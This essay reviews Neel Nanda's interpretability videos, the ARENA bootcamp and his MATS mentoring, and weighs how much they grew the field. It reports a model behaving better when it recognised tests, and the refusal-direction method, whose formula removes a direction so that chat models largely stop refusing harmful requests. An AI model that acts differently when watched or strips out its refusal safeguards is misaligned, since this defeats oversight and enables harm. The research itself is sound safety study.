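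The DeepMind team had already argued in the post that interpretability researchers have skills, tools and tastes that transfer to other problems. People who have spent years acquiring those skills would like this to be true, but the team's main example supports it. When Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%, largely because the model had become better at recognising tests. Lindsey's team found a direction in the model's activations that corresponded to this awareness and subtracted it. Misaligned behaviour then appeared about 8% of the time. Nanda used the same case in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) to argue for simple methods, since basic steering had worked better than more complex techniques.

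Steering takes little more than the material in the early videos. In an exercise from the 2025 guide, the learner runs a small model on 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones and saves the residual stream at a middle layer. She subtracts one average from the other,

v = mean(h_happy) − mean(h_sad)

and adds a multiple of the result while the model writes:

h′ = h + αv

Steering adds a vector to a model's residual stream that should change its answers, for example by making them more cheerful. Activation patching replaces a vector in the residual stream instead, but both use the same kind of hook. A viewer who has written GPT-2 and followed a patching experiment therefore needs only a few new lines of code to try steering.

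Priorities could also move back towards studying individual neurons. Superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap, was the main reason for building sparse autoencoders. A famous piece of evidence for it was a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In October 2026 Cammarata argued in an essay for Goodfire that researchers had misread such cases. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news digest that summarises MIT Technology Review's coverage, he thinks the neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. He also reports that almost no neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were interpretable at first, but that 99–100% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and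 colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to language models, finding that people can describe their neurons concisely and predict when they will fire.

Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. Chris Potts of Stanford considers it little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center replied that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what goes on inside the best models. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) takes a position in between. She expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where compression is more necessary, but not in the neurons, where she thinks the overlaps would create too much noise. If Cammarata or Linsefors is right about neurons, it makes sense again to study them one at a time, which was the main activity in the largest category of Nanda's 2022 list.

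So a video's age is a poor guide to its value, and the argument about transferable skills applies to some videos much better than others. It applies fully to the transformer tutorials, because current models differ from GPT-2 in details (a neuron now usually multiplies two values together, as Tigges and colleagues explain) but still have a residual stream that attention and MLPs write to. It also applies to the research recordings, if viewers watch how Nanda works and don't adopt his topics. The walkthroughs of the transformer framework and induction heads still explain vocabulary that researchers use every day. The John and Mary walkthrough is still a good introduction to patching, though a similar project would now need to find more than a circuit.

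The walkthrough of modular addition is the hardest to defend on these grounds. Its Fourier analysis is of little use for most questions about language models, and Nanda advises against new research on such toy models. Viewers can still learn from it how to check an explanation by deleting parts of the model, but a beginner with only a month for the basics should probably skip it.

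## ARENA, MATS and the channel's part in the field's growth

Viewers cannot learn from a video whether their own code is right, or whether the project they spent a month on was a poor choice. How much this matters depends on the skill they are trying to learn. They can get quick feedback on code but only slow feedback on research taste, the intuition for which problems, experiments and directions are worth pursuing.

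Speaking to 80,000 Hours in 2025, Nanda compared the learner to a neural network that trains its intuitions on data. Coding gives a learner dozens of examples a day, but choosing projects gives only four a year if each project takes three months, and it may be unclear why any of them failed. Nanda therefore advises beginners to rely on a mentor's judgment about which projects to choose, if they can.

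The skills also take very different amounts of time to use. Writing code takes most of the time in a project, and a busy supervisor can't do it for a student. But a supervisor may need only a few minutes to see that a planned experiment won't settle the question. The research recordings let viewers watch this kind of judgement, but viewers can't ask Nanda about their own projects. Two training programmes with close ties to Nanda fill these gaps, ARENA by providing exercises and MATS by providing mentors.

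### ARENA

ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a four-to-five-week coding bootcamp in London whose exercises are free online. Its founder, Callum McDougall, wrote the tutorials on TransformerLens and induction heads that Nanda was already recommending in 2022. ARENA taught transformers and mechanistic interpretability from early on, including in its six-week second run.

The interpretability week covers many of the same topics as the walkthroughs. Participants build a transformer, learn TransformerLens, look for induction heads and study the circuit that completes the sentence about John and Mary. They go on to superposition, sparse autoencoders and linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations. Unlike viewers of the walkthroughs, they have to reproduce the results themselves. An algorithm pairs them using their daily feedback on earlier partners,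 and they can call a teaching assistant when they get stuck.

In early 2026, ARENA's three guest speakers that week were McDougall, Nanda and Arthur Conmy, all from Google DeepMind's interpretability team. Conmy had been a guest in the John and Mary walkthrough. ARENA ran the course again that summer without Nanda as a speaker, and surveyed participants in much the same way.

| | ARENA 7.0 (January–February 2026) | ARENA 8.0 (May–June 2026) |
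|---|---|---|
| Applications | about 370 | 571 |
| Participants who finished | 29 | 26 |
| Confidence in interpretability, out of 10 | 3.7 before, 7.0 after | 3.7 before, 6.4 after |
| Confidence in identifying circuits, out of 10 | 4.2 before, 8.7 after | 4.3 before, 7.9 after |
| Estimated time to learn the week's content alone | 3.2 weeks | 2.4 weeks |
| Participants whose favourite part was interpretability | 15 | 9 |

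ARENA measured progress with surveys rather than a test, so the ratings are good evidence that participants left feeling more able but weaker evidence that they had become more able. People's idea of a 7 can also change as they discover how much there is to know. Participants who rated themselves too low at the start will seem to have improved more than they did, and those who rated themselves too high will seem to have improved less. When ARENA asked about this afterwards, roughly equal numbers in the winter group thought they had rated themselves too high, too low and about right. In the summer group most thought they had been about right, but a sizeable minority said too low and only two said too high, so the summer gains may be somewhat inflated.

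Questions about a specific task are harder to misread. In the summer, participants' average confidence in building a one-layer transformer from scratch rose from 6.6 to 9.2. But ARENA had no comparison group. It could easily find one among rejected applicants. It received 571 applications for about 30 places, so many capable people must have narrowly missed out, and some probably worked through the free exercises at home.

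The estimates of time saved are guesses, and the winter participants made theirs at the end of a course they had rated 9.7 out of 10 for enjoyment. The drop to 2.4 weeks is also hard to interpret. Language models may have become better tutors, but several summer participants also found the pace of the interpretability week too intense, and some said they got through only about half the material, so they would have needed less time to learn the same amount alone.

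If the estimates are roughly right, a determined person could cover the week's content alone in under a month, but she would have to keep going. One summer participant said the main benefit was less the speed than "the structure and motivation for it to actually happen". Another doubted they would have learned even a tenth of the curriculum alone. People who apply to a bootcamp probably need structure more than those who teach themselves and never apply. Still, the lack of structure is a real limit on free teaching material of any kind, including ARENA's own.

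### Nanda's scholars at MATS

In 2025 Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he took on eight MATS scholars about every six months, put them into pairs, and met each pair for an hour and a half a week. The four meetings took six hours, which he fit into about one evening. He admitted he was bad at getting people to move on and had about 16 scholars at the time. He often didn't read their code and just hoped it wasn't full of bugs.

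Over a 12-week programme, each pair gets about 18 hours of meetings, which they use to choose a problem, design experiments, look for other explanations of a result and decide when to give up. Nanda also suggests a way for scholars to train their taste. Before a meeting, a scholar writes down her questions and the answers she expects from her mentor. When he answers differently, she asks why. In an hour she gets several examples of his judgement about her own project, instead of waiting months to see how it turns out.

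Applicants to Nanda's MATS stream do a small research project. In his 2025 call for applications, *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open (Due Aug 29)*, Nanda asked them to spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice, and up to two more hours writing a summary. He wanted to learn something new from each application. His stream doesn't use interviews, according to his comment quoted in *My experience applying to MATS 6.0*.

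About 32 applicants enter a paid five-week online phase. They spend three weeks on part-time, mostly self-directed preparation, then two weeks on a full-time research sprint in pairs. About eight go on to the 12-week programme in Berkeley, based largely on their sprint. *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025) announced another five-week online phase for about 32 people in February and March 2026.

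Nanda gives applicants a folder of text files to load into a language model. It contains ARENA tutorials, key papers, software documentation and his own blog posts. A text-only folder would exclude videos anyway, so their absence is poor evidence of how useful he thinks videos are.

By August 2025, Nanda had mentored 50 junior researchers and supervised more than 30 MATS papers, and he counted 15 papers at top conferences. Seven of his former scholars were doing interpretability research at frontier AI companies, and two led research teams at the UK AI Security Institute. Five of the eight scholars in his cohort at the time had started with minimal experience in the field.

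One of the best-known papers from his stream is "Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" (2024), whose first author is Andy Arditi. Arditi and his co-authors found a direction in a chat model's activations with the same subtraction as in Nanda's happiness exercise, using harmful and harmless requests instead of happy and sad prompts. They then scaled this direction to length one, called it r, and removed it from the residual stream h wherever it appeared:

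h′ = h − (h · r) r

The model then largely stopped refusing harmful requests. When they added the direction instead, it refused harmless ones. Both changes worked in 13 openly available chat models, the largest with 72 billion parameters. The main difficulty was thinking of the question, since the mathematics was simple.

Another scholar, Paul Bogdan, led "Thought Anchors" (2025), a paper on models that write out their reasoning before they answer. To find out how much a sentence matters, Bogdan and his colleagues had the model rewrite its reasoning many times from that sentence onward and measured how much the final answers changed. In 2026 McDougall wrote ARENA exercises on this work, so bootcamp participants now learn from research that came out of Nanda's mentoring. ARENA (2025) also lists MATS among the places its alumni have gone.

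These outcomes are impressive, but they reflect both Nanda's teaching and his selection of scholars. Anyone who does well in a 12-hour research task and then in a two-week sprint against some 30 others already had good prospects. Conmy and Josh Engels, both now at Google DeepMind, had several interpretability papers before they became his scholars, and Nanda claims only that they say he still added "a fair amount of value". The people who dropped out after the online phase are not a clean comparison group, because many of them also got help. In one 2025 round, Nanda helped eight to ten of them write papers based on their sprints, and five found other mentors at MATS.

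### How much the field has grown

The only estimate that goes back to the start is very rough. In 2025, Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours said the field had grown in five years from probably a handful of people to potentially hundreds. Anthropic's interpretability team also grew quickly. Nanda was about the fourth person on it, and he estimated its size at more than 25 people in 2025.

Academic workshops provide firmer numbers, but only from 2024. *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Happening at ICML 2024* (2024), which announced the first workshop, described it as a lagging indicator that the field was gaining academic legitimacy. *An analysis of AI-generated content at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop* (Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee, 2026) reports 143 submissions in 2024, 320 in 2025 and 801 in 2026. The 2025 workshop had more than 600 attendees, according to *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*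 (Lee and Arcuschin Moreno), which is consistent with Wiblin's "hundreds".

Submissions grew 5.6-fold in two years, but the number of researchers probably grew less, because AI tools have made it much easier to produce something that looks like a paper. Single-author papers rose from 9% of submissions to 24%, and one person was first author on six in 2026. Arditi and colleagues, who chaired the workshop, ran every paper through a detector of AI-written text, and single-author papers looked more AI-generated than average. They rejected 59 submissions before review because the abstract made no sense or the references were badly fabricated. Excluding all single-author papers is too strict, but even then submissions grew from about 130 to about 610, or 4.7-fold.

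Some of the growth also reflects broader use of the word "mechanistic". Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, describe four uses of the word. The narrowest technical sense requires a causal claim about how a model works, while a broader one covers any study of a model's internals. The word can also refer to a particular community, or to all interpretability research. They explain why language researchers who had long studied neural networks came to accept this last use. When these researchers submit to a "mechanistic" workshop, the field appears to grow although nobody has entered it. The organisers of the first workshop welcomed work on model internals even if it wasn't "traditional" mechanistic interpretability.

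The major AI conferences are also growing roughly exponentially, so part of the rise would have happened in almost any branch of machine learning. The figures start too late to test the channel's influence properly. Nanda posted his first walkthrough more than a year and a half before the first workshop, at a time when newcomers had few alternatives, so any large effect the channel had probably came before the figures begin.

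### How much of the growth the channel caused

Crediting the channel with much of this growth assumes that people found it, that they learned from it, and that some of them would not have become researchers without it.

There is good evidence that people found the channel. The videos were free, they appeared early, and Nanda linked to them from guides that many beginners used. The first walkthrough has far more views than the field has researchers. Some of those views are repeat visits or people who left after two minutes, but even a small fraction would be a lot of people for a field this size.

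There is less evidence that people learned from the videos, and most of it is comments from satisfied viewers. ARENA's surveys are larger and more systematic, but they measure the effect of five weeks of exercises, teaching assistants and full-time study. They are only indirect evidence that the videos can teach people, since they show that people with a technical background can learn this material fairly quickly.

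Little evidence links the videos to career changes. The seven former scholars at frontier companies are evidence of Nanda's mentoring and eye for talent. Conmy, the most prominent of them, first appears on the channel as a guest explaining his own paper. MATS reports that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency and security, but that figure covers all its mentors and subjects.

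It is hard to show that even a full-time programme changed people's careers. At the end of ARENA's summer course, six of the 26 participants had jobs in AI safety lined up, but all six had received their offers before the course began. Another six were in hiring processes, and ARENA credits only two of those to the programme. Five weeks of daily contact produced two clear cases by the final day, so few career changes are likely to be traceable to a video alone. However, some effects will take longer to appear, and a video can have thousands of viewers.

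Nanda's own entry into the field, before the channel existed, suggests that papers, personal contact and a job offer can be enough to bring someone in, though his is a single case. He told 80,000 Hours that Chris Olah's work on image models had made him think neural networks might be understandable after all. The most useful result of a careers call with the organisation was an introduction to established researchers, who made the work seem like a sensible career. Olah then offered him a job.

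All of these became more common after 2022. Anthropic, whose early papers were the subject of the first walkthroughs, kept publishing. Laboratories hired, which gave people a reason to learn the methods. ChatGPT came out less than seven weeks after the first walkthrough and made many people curious about language models. Nanda thinks going into AI safety would be a much more obvious choice today than it was for him.

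Grants also helped ARENA train researchers. Open Philanthropy recommended £245,895 for the programme in 2024, following earlier support in November 2023 (*Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator AI Safety Technical Program 2024*, 2024). The next year's grant was £817,200, more than three times as much (*Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator AI Safety Technical Program 2025*, 2025). Such funding lets ARENA provide housing, food and teaching assistants, support that people who had struggled to study alone said they needed.

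Saphra and Wiegreffe describe a community of language researchers that predates the mechanistic one and later developed in parallel with it. Its members didn't need Nanda to introduce them to the insides of neural networks, and some of their methods have lasted better than the newer ones. Nanda, for example, now calls himself a big convert to probes, which he told 80,000 Hours are much older than mechanistic interpretability.

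Some of these causes may have depended on teaching, because laboratories can only hire people who know the methods, and in 2022 these were unusually hard to learn from the papers. This is the best argument for giving Nanda substantial credit, but it applies to his teaching as a whole. Someone who started in January 2023 might have read his guide, done McDougall's exercises with Nanda's library, watched two walkthroughs and chosen a problem from his list. If she is a researcher now, she probably couldn't say how much she owes to the videos.
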